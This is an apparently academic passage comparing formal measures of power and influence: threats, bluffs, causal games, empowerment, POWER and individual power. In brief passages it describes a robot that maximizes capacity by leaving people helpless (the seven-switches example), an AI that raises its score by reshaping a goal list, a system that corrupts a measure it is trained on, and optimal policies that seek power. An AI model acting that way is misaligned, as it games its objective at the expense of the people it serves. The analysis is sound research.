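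In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect, so the person whose reaction matters may never need to do or say anything. If a legislature drops a bill because it expects a veto, a researcher who counts vetoes will find none. The slave who flatters a kind master may be in a similar position. The master has never punished him, but the slave might behave quite differently if the master had no power to do so.

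In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to hurt is most successful when it stays in reserve, unlike brute force, which succeeds when someone uses it. Latent violence is what influences a person's choice, because harm gives them a reason to comply only while they can still avoid it.

Records of punishment can be misleading about how well a threat works. Suppose B disobeys by mistake 5% of the time, and A punishes each mistake. Without conditioning on B's choices, the mutual information between A's actions and B's later states is $h(0.05)=0.286$ bits. If B stops making mistakes, this falls to 0, so A seems to lose influence as its threat becomes more effective. Conditioning on B's choices gives 0 in both cases, because A follows a fixed rule.

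Harsanyi wanted any statement of power to include its cost, which also works differently for threats. An army that has to fight for a town takes losses even if it wins, but A has to carry out a threatened punishment only if B disobeys. A threat can therefore cost A very little when it works and be ruinous when it fails.

### A bluff

Now suppose that A has lost the means to punish B, and B doesn't know it. Whatever A does, B's state stays the same, so the capacity and the realized influence are both 0. But B still obeys, for the same reason as before.

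To obey, B doesn't have to be sure that A can punish it. If B thinks there is a probability $p$ that disobedience will lead to punishment, disobeying is worth $1-3p$, which is negative when $p$ is above one third. B therefore obeys when $p$ is 40%, even though it thinks disobedience would probably go unpunished.

As long as B obeys every time, a real threat and a bluff produce identical records. They come apart the first time B disobeys, whether on purpose or by mistake, because B then finds out that A does nothing. (A might also have chosen to let it go, so one test may not be enough to convince B.)

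Schelling's account covers a successful bluff, since he counts violence that the victim merely believes the other side can inflict. French and Raven's account does too, because they based coercive power on B's perception that A can punish it. A therefore has coercive power over B for as long as B believes the bluff. The value of Dahl's measure, $M$, depends on what one treats as A's action. It is 0 if the action is the punishment, but if the action is announcing the threat, it may be as high as it was for Jones, the student Dahl threatened to fail. Jones would probably have read the book even if a university rule had secretly prevented Dahl from failing him.

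### Changing A's policy and letting B adapt

The calculations so far have changed A's actions and held B's policy fixed. To measure the influence of a threat, one can instead change A's policy and let B respond. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal method for this. Its models, called causal games, represent both each agent's actions and the policy behind them. Arrows between the policies show which agents would adjust their own policy if another agent's policy changed.

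An intervention can be post-policy or pre-policy. A post-policy intervention happens after all the agents have chosen their rules, so none of them can adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before they choose, and they know about it, so they are in effect playing a slightly different game.

In the main example, a worker chooses whether to go to university before applying for a job. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. The firm gains from hiring hard workers and loses from hiring lazy ones, but its automated hiring system has information only about the worker's education. In one Nash equilibrium, everybody goes to university, and the firm hires all graduates but at most 60% of applicants without a degree.

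Suppose a lottery now sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its old rule, and the average worker gets between 1.75 and 3.25, depending on how many non-graduates the firm hires. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its rule, it realizes that it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. Hammond and colleagues calculate that it then does best to hire everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25. The difference comes entirely from the firm's adjustment, since the lottery is the same in both cases.

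The same method can measure A's threat. Let $R$ be A's rule and $W$ what B chooses to do after learning it. A's capacity to influence B through its choice of rule is then

$$C_{\text{rule}}=\max_{p(r)} I(R;W),$$

where someone sets $R$ before B chooses its own policy. If A picks "never punish" half the time and "punish only disobedience" the other half, B disobeys in the first case and obeys in the second, so the capacity is 1 bit. Shannon's method for channels with a visible condition also used rules as inputs, but there the receiver's behaviour stayed the same whichever rule the sender picked. Here B's response to the rule is the whole effect. If somebody changed A's rule without telling B, B would go on as before and the value would be 0.

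This method doesn't yet handle the bluff, because Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know how the game works. B therefore knows that A can't punish it, and disobeys whatever rule A adopts. Hammond and colleagues mention that one could relax this assumption, but doing so would introduce complications that they don't address.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows interventions that only some of the agents can see, and each agent chooses its rule based on the changes visible to it. The bluff can be modeled this way by starting with an A that can punish B and then removing that ability. B keeps obeying if it doesn't see the change, but disobeys if it does. Since A can't punish B in either case, the difference must come from what B believes.

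One can therefore use the rule B believes A follows as the input. The table compares the possible choices, with all values in bits.

| What somebody varies, and what it affects | A can punish | A is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| A's action, on B's later state | 1 | 0 |
| A's rule, without B's knowledge, on B's choice | 0 | 0 |
| A's rule, when B knows it and knows what A can do, on B's choice | 1 | 0 |
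| A's rule as B believes it, when B thinks A can punish, on B's choice | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row detects the influence of a successful bluff. It is also the hardest to measure, because an experimenter would have to change what B believes without changing anything else.

Even a real ability to punish may have no effect on B's choice. Suppose A loses 1 by punishing B and gains 2 if B obeys. Once B has disobeyed, A can only lose by punishing it. The game then has two equilibria. In one, A would punish disobedience, and B obeys. In the other, A would never punish, and B disobeys. Hammond and colleagues' method gives a separate answer for each equilibrium, so it doesn't settle whether B obeys. But the equilibrium in which B obeys relies on a non-credible threat, meaning one that A wouldn't want to carry out. Hammond and colleagues show how to rule out such equilibria by examining parts of the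 game separately. If B reasons this way, it will disobey, even though A could punish it and has a capacity of 1 bit over B's state.

A can change this if it can bind itself in advance, for example by building a machine that punishes disobedience automatically. Mishra and colleagues use their framework to represent such commitments, in which an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. In the example, commitment raises A's payoff from 0 to 2. A's power over B's choice therefore depends on which rules A can credibly adopt, and this can't be determined from the channel from A's actions to B's state.

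Another difficulty with using B's beliefs as the input is that A may not control them. The women in *Being Free, Feeling Free* who avoid jogging at dusk because they fear assault have changed their behaviour, possibly in response to a very small risk, but no particular stranger made them do it or could talk them out of it. A measure of A's own influence needs an input that A can set, such as what it announces. Suppose B always believes A's threats to punish disobedience, but believes a promise of leniency only half the time and otherwise suspects a trick. The capacity from A's announcements to B's choice is then 0.322 bits instead of 1, although B obeys more often than it would if it believed everything. If B never believes a promise of leniency, the capacity is 0. B then obeys whatever A announces, and A is much like the man on Dahl's street corner, except that B may be obeying because of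 something A did long ago.

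## Whether a larger capacity means more power to reach goals

If power means being able to get what one wants, a larger channel capacity might not mean more power, because capacity counts every effect that an observer can tell apart, including effects that nobody would want. A may have more bits of influence over B by controlling a panel of lamps in B's cellar than by controlling the lock on B's front door, but most people would rather let a stranger control the lamps.

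Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this problem for a person who shares a world with a robot. The person has one of $N$ possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. Let $G$ be the goal and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows from the starting state $s$. They prove that

$$L(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\; C(s).$$

The leftmost term, $L(s)$, is a lower bound that depends on how often the person would attain each goal. The second term is goal revelation, the number of bits someone watching the states would learn about the person's goal. The third is the directed information from the person's actions to the states, which is the person's realized influence, and the last is the capacity.

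The running example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose A wants B to be in state 0 or state 1, with equal probability, and has one step to achieve this.

| What A does | Goal attained | Floor | Information about the goal | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends the signal for the state it wants | 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| does so, but slips in 10% of cases | 82% | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
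| always sends the opposite signal | 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| ignores its goal and tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| always sends 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

### Why the order holds

Suppose an observer sees what happened and guesses that A wanted it. If no outcome can satisfy two goals at once, this guess is right whenever A attains its goal. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which A fails. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the uncertainty left about the goal is then at most $h(e)+e\log_2(N-1)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the second allows for any of the other $N-1$ goals when it is wrong. If all goals are equally likely, the uncertainty at the start was $\log_2 N$, so the observer has learned at least

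$$L=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1).$$

The floor is 0 if A does no better than random guessing. In the table's first row, $N=2$ and $e=0.1$, so the floor is $1-0.469=0.531$ bits.

The next step holds because A's goal can affect the world only through A's actions. The directed information therefore contains everything the states reveal about the goal, plus whatever variation in A's actions has nothing to do with the goal:

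$$I(A\to\xi\mid s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)+I(A\to\xi\mid G,s).$$

When A slips in 10% of cases, 0.320 of its 0.531 bits concern its goal and the other 0.211 come from the slips. None of the coin tosser's 0.531 bits concern its goal.

The ordinary data-processing inequality is not enough here, because actions can respond to earlier states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a small example in which the states are pure noise and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched their goal. The states alone carry no information about the goal, but anyone who also hears the report can use the first state to infer something about it. The proof therefore uses directed information, and its last step applies the earlier inequality between realized and potential influence.

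The chain implies that capacity limits how often A can attain its goal. If the capacity is 0.531 bits and A has two equally likely goals, A can attain its goal at most 90% of the time on average. With four equally likely goals, the limit is about 66%. But the chain sets no lower limit, so A could have a large capacity and never attain its goal.

### Why a purposeful agent leaves capacity unused

Someone with $N$ possible goals can reveal at most $\log_2 N$ bits about which one they have. If they follow a fixed rule for each goal, all of their realized influence is information about the goal, so it has the same limit. A driver might be able to reach a thousand towns but only ever want to visit one of four. Their capacity is nearly 10 bits, but they use at most 2.

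Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore argue that unused capacity is not a defect in a person's behaviour. Reaching the capacity requires varying one's actions to make them informative, and a person who wants something has no reason to do that. It also follows that low realized influence is weak evidence that anything is blocking a person. The driver's realized influence would still be 2 bits if somebody closed the roads to the other 996 towns.

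A robot that tries to raise the person's capacity has the opposite problem. It gets as much credit for opening a road the person will never want as for opening one of the four that matter, and there are usually far more unwanted roads.

### Seven useless switches

This can lead the robot to make the person helpless. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hall that leads to four rooms and wants to enter a particular one. There is also a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. The robot decides which controls work, and the person has three steps.

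If the robot makes the switches work and blocks the rooms, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That gives 8 distinguishable options per step and $8^3=512$ sequences, so the capacity is $\log_2 512=9$ bits. If the robot freezes the switches and opens the rooms, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives only $4\times 3+1=13$ sequences.

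| What works | Capacity | Information about the goal | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| the switches | 9 | 0 | none |
| the doors to the rooms | 3.70 | 2 | all |

A robot that maximizes capacity would choose the switches. Five switches are enough for this, however many steps there are, and adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

The robot would make the same choice if the capacities counted only the final state, as the original definition of empowerment does, instead of every sequence of states. After three steps the board can be in 64 different positions and the person in 5 different places, so the capacities would be 6 bits for the board and 2.32 bits for the person.

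Using the switches to signal the desired room would not help the person much either. The states would reveal up to 2 bits about the goal, but the rooms would stay shut unless the robot also read the signals and acted on them.

The same calculation applies to transfer empowerment. If the seven switches worked lamps in B's cellar that B could sense, A would have 9 bits of transfer empowerment over B in three steps. With a lock that it could open or close at each step, A would have at most 3 bits. One defence of capacity is that the switches are useless only for the goals on the list. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would work before anyone knew the goals, and a switch that does nothing of interest today might matter later. But this defence is hard to extend to the rooms, because the robot gives up things the person is known to want for things they might conceivably come to want.

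### Swapped goals

Information about the goal doesn't guarantee attainment either. In the earlier case of the two interfaces, swapping the results cut attainment from 90% to 0 but left the information at 0.9 bits. With either interface, 90% of outcomes show which of two equally likely goals the person has, giving 1 bit each. The rest are failures that look the same for both goals and give no information. The floor does change with the swap, from 0.531 bits to 0.

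Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same is true for any number of goals and any way of rearranging them. So no formula that uses only the information about the goal can guarantee a minimum rate of success. They credit an earlier version of this point to Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, who noted that randomly rearranging the keys of an interface doesn't change how much information each command carries about the next state. To deal with this, Reddy and colleagues assumed that people give less consistent commands when an interface is confusing, and rewarded consistency. Measuring attainment directly doesn't require this assumption.

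This example assumes that the person keeps acting as before after the swap. Someone who found out about the swap could press the other button and be back at 90%. The unchanged capacity therefore correctly measures what this person could do, and the attainment of 0 what they would manage as things stand.

### Random environments

Both counterexamples were constructed to make the measures disagree, so they don't show how often the measures disagree in other cases. The simulation of 50,000 random channels described earlier consisted of 1,000 environments with 50 starting states each. In each environment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked which state scored best on each measure. Since the person followed a fixed rule for each goal, realized influence and information about the goal were equal.

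The same state had the highest capacity and the most realized influence in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most realized influence also had the highest floor in 41.8%. The floor averaged 0.274 bits, about 55% of realized influence. Two unrelated measures would rank the same one of 50 states highest only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare these rates to a coin flip. The disagreements also tended to be small, as the state with the most realized influence was on average at the 98th percentile for capacity.

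But the set-up favours agreement, as they point out. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and every goal was matched with its own outcome, so nothing was swapped. Adding useless switches or swapping outcomes could reduce the agreement to nothing. Even without these changes, agreement fell as the problems grew. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items, fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Capacity is therefore probably a reasonable stand-in for goal-directed influence in small problems where every outcome matters to someone, but real environments have vast numbers of states that matter to nobody.

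### POWER

If the objection to capacity is that it ignores goals, one can define power by goals from the start. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* does this with a quantity it calls POWER. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number, and POWER averages over many such functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

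$V^*_R$ is the total reward that the best policy for $R$ collects from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of $k$ states and stay there. POWER is then the expected value of the largest of $k$ such numbers, which is $k/(k+1)$. This is 0.5 with one option, 0.67 with two, 0.8 with four and 0.89 with eight. Each time the number of options doubles, the capacity rises by one bit, but POWER rises by less and less, because an agent with many options probably already has a good one.

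POWER can also separate situations that the original form of empowerment can't. Suppose A decides which of two rooms B spends the morning in, and which of two other rooms B spends the afternoon in. In one building each morning room leads to only one of the afternoon rooms, and in another building A can combine them freely. A's capacity over B's location is 1 bit at either time of day in both buildings. But if A cares about both times of day, with random rewards as before, its best plan earns 0.62 per half-day on average in the first building and 0.67 in the other. (A capacity that counts whole sequences of states also separates them, at 1 bit and 2 bits.)

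The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all the reward lies in a dead end, the dead end has the greatest POWER. The paper's theorems therefore compare two states under every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of all the other's useful options plus others, at least as many reassignments give it more POWER than the other state as give it less.

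POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which causes the same problem as in the example of the safe with the six-digit code. In the paper's example, some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. An alternative version uses the best policy the agent knows. The paper applies it to an agent that can reach five end states, two of them only by finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With the random rewards used above, the agent has a value of 5/6 if it knows all the routes, 3/4 if it has not found the two rare ones, and 1/2 if it acts at random.

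### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build this kind of limit into the definition. For each goal $g$, they ask with what probability a person would attain it if they were pursuing it, given how that person actually behaves. They call this capability $C_g(s)$, and discount it if the goal takes time to reach. Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

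$$P(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as the capacity in that case. Heitzig and Potham derive the form of the sum from a list of conditions. One of them is that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses, which requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be above 1. They suggest 2. (The floor of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a function of individual power. With $\zeta=1$ and no discount, the sum divided by $N$ is just the average rate of success.)

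In the running example, if A's two goals are to have B in state 0 and to have B in state 1, A attains each 90% of the time, so its individual power is $\log_2(2\times 0.9^2)=0.696$ bits. If B's state were a coin toss that A couldn't affect, the value would be $\log_2(2\times 0.5^2)=-1$ bit. Negative values are odd for a quantity in bits, but they mean that chance decides the outcome.

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as the capacity when $\zeta=1$, there is a single step, every outcome is a goal and the person is fully rational. In the running example, power is 0.848 bits and capacity is 0.531 bits. The inequality fails for people who make mistakes, as Heitzig and Potham show with the example of a menu. In it, each option meets a different goal, and the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others.

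| Options on the menu | Picks the right one | Capacity | Individual power ($\zeta=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.38 |

Individual power is highest at 19 options. A robot that maximized the capacity would add options for ever.

Reversing the wire between A and B also affects the three measures differently. In this table, POWER is calculated using rewards that depend only on B's state.

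| | Wire as usual | Reversed, and A knows | Reversed, and A doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| POWER | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Individual power ($\zeta=2$) | 0.696 | 0.696 | −5.64 |

All of these notions measure potential. If A is happy with B in state 0 and always sends 0, it still gets its full score on each, because each measures what A could attain if it wanted something else. Individual power is the least hypothetical, since it changes A's goal but leaves A's skills and beliefs as they are.

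### Goals that concern another agent

Neither goal-based measure includes a theory of power over others. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how one person can influence what another can attain, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* says it is not yet formally understood when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Extending either measure to cover power over others requires deciding whose goals count.

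If A's goals count, one can restrict them to goals about B's state, as in the last table. But A can attain a goal without influencing anything. Suppose A wants B to be warm, fed and safe, and B will be all three whatever A does. A attains three goals with certainty, so its individual power over B is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, but its capacity is 0. The chain of inequalities doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to goals that exclude one another.

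If B's goals count, A's power is how much A can change B's individual power. In the gatekeeper example, with one goal for each room, B's individual power is either 3 bits or 0, the same as its empowerment, so A can take away 3 bits. The result is the same for a B that always stays at home, because individual power depends on where B would go if it wanted to. Individual power therefore gives a robot a reason to open the door for a person who always stays at home, while realized influence does not.

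Some lies also reduce individual power. If A convinces B that an open door is locked, B won't try the door, whatever its goal, so its individual power is 0. B's capacity is still 3 bits. The lie therefore reduces B's individual power as much as locking the door would, even though the door hasn't changed.

But individual power takes the other agent's policy as given, so the slave of a kind master has as much of it as a free person with the same options. As a correction, Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot people might come to depend on should assume a small probability that it will turn into an agent that minimizes people's power. A similar assumption about the master would give the slave less individual power than the free person. The size of the difference would depend on how likely the master was assumed to be to change, so this approach is closer to Carter and Kramer's view of freedom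 than to Pettit's.

### What goals cost

Capacity can be calculated from the channel alone, but the goal-based measures also require a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. In the gatekeeper example, the choice of goals can change the result a lot. If B goes to a random room when the door is open, A can keep B in room 1 with certainty, get it to leave with probability 7/8, and get it into any particular other room with probability 1/8.

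| A's possible goals | Individual power over B ($\zeta=2$) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| B stays, B leaves | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| B is in room 1, in room 2, and so on up to room 8 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Replacing one broad goal with seven narrow ones cuts individual power by four fifths but leaves capacity unchanged. A robot that could influence the list of goals could therefore raise its score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave this problem to a companion paper.

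Heitzig and Potham's solution is to treat every possible state as a goal, so nobody has to list the goals. But the result then depends on how finely the model describes the states. The problem of the useless switches also returns, because each position of the board would count as something the person might want.

The other requirement is a model of what the agent would do to pursue each goal. Individual power needs this model explicitly, and POWER avoids it only by assuming perfect play. Records can't supply the whole model, because they show how people pursue goals they have had, while the measure also covers goals they have never had. A mistake in the model can matter as much as a mistake about the wiring, as the example of the reversed wire showed.

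Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer one result that needs only records. Let $p$ be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and $q$ the average share of all the goals on the list that come true, whether or not the person wanted them. The states then reveal at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

bits about the goal, even if goals overlap. For example, if the users of some service get what they want 80% of the time, and a typical session satisfies 2 of the 10 goals on the list, then $p=0.8$, $q=0.2$ and the bound is 1.2 bits. By the chain, the users' capacity must be at least 1.2 bits as well. In the example of the B that is warm, fed and safe whatever A does, $p$ and $q$ are both 1 and the bound is correctly 0.

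The formula is also positive when people attain their goals less often than chance would predict, so anyone who uses it has to check that $p$ is greater than $q$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using it to monitor how much power the users of an AI system keep. They advise against training the system on it, because a system rewarded according to the measurement would corrupt it.

The bound also assumes that the goal is independent of whatever else decides the outcome. If people learn to want what is going to happen anyway, $p$ rises but their capacity doesn't. A record of their goals and successes would then make them look powerful, like the senator in Dahl's problem of the chameleon.
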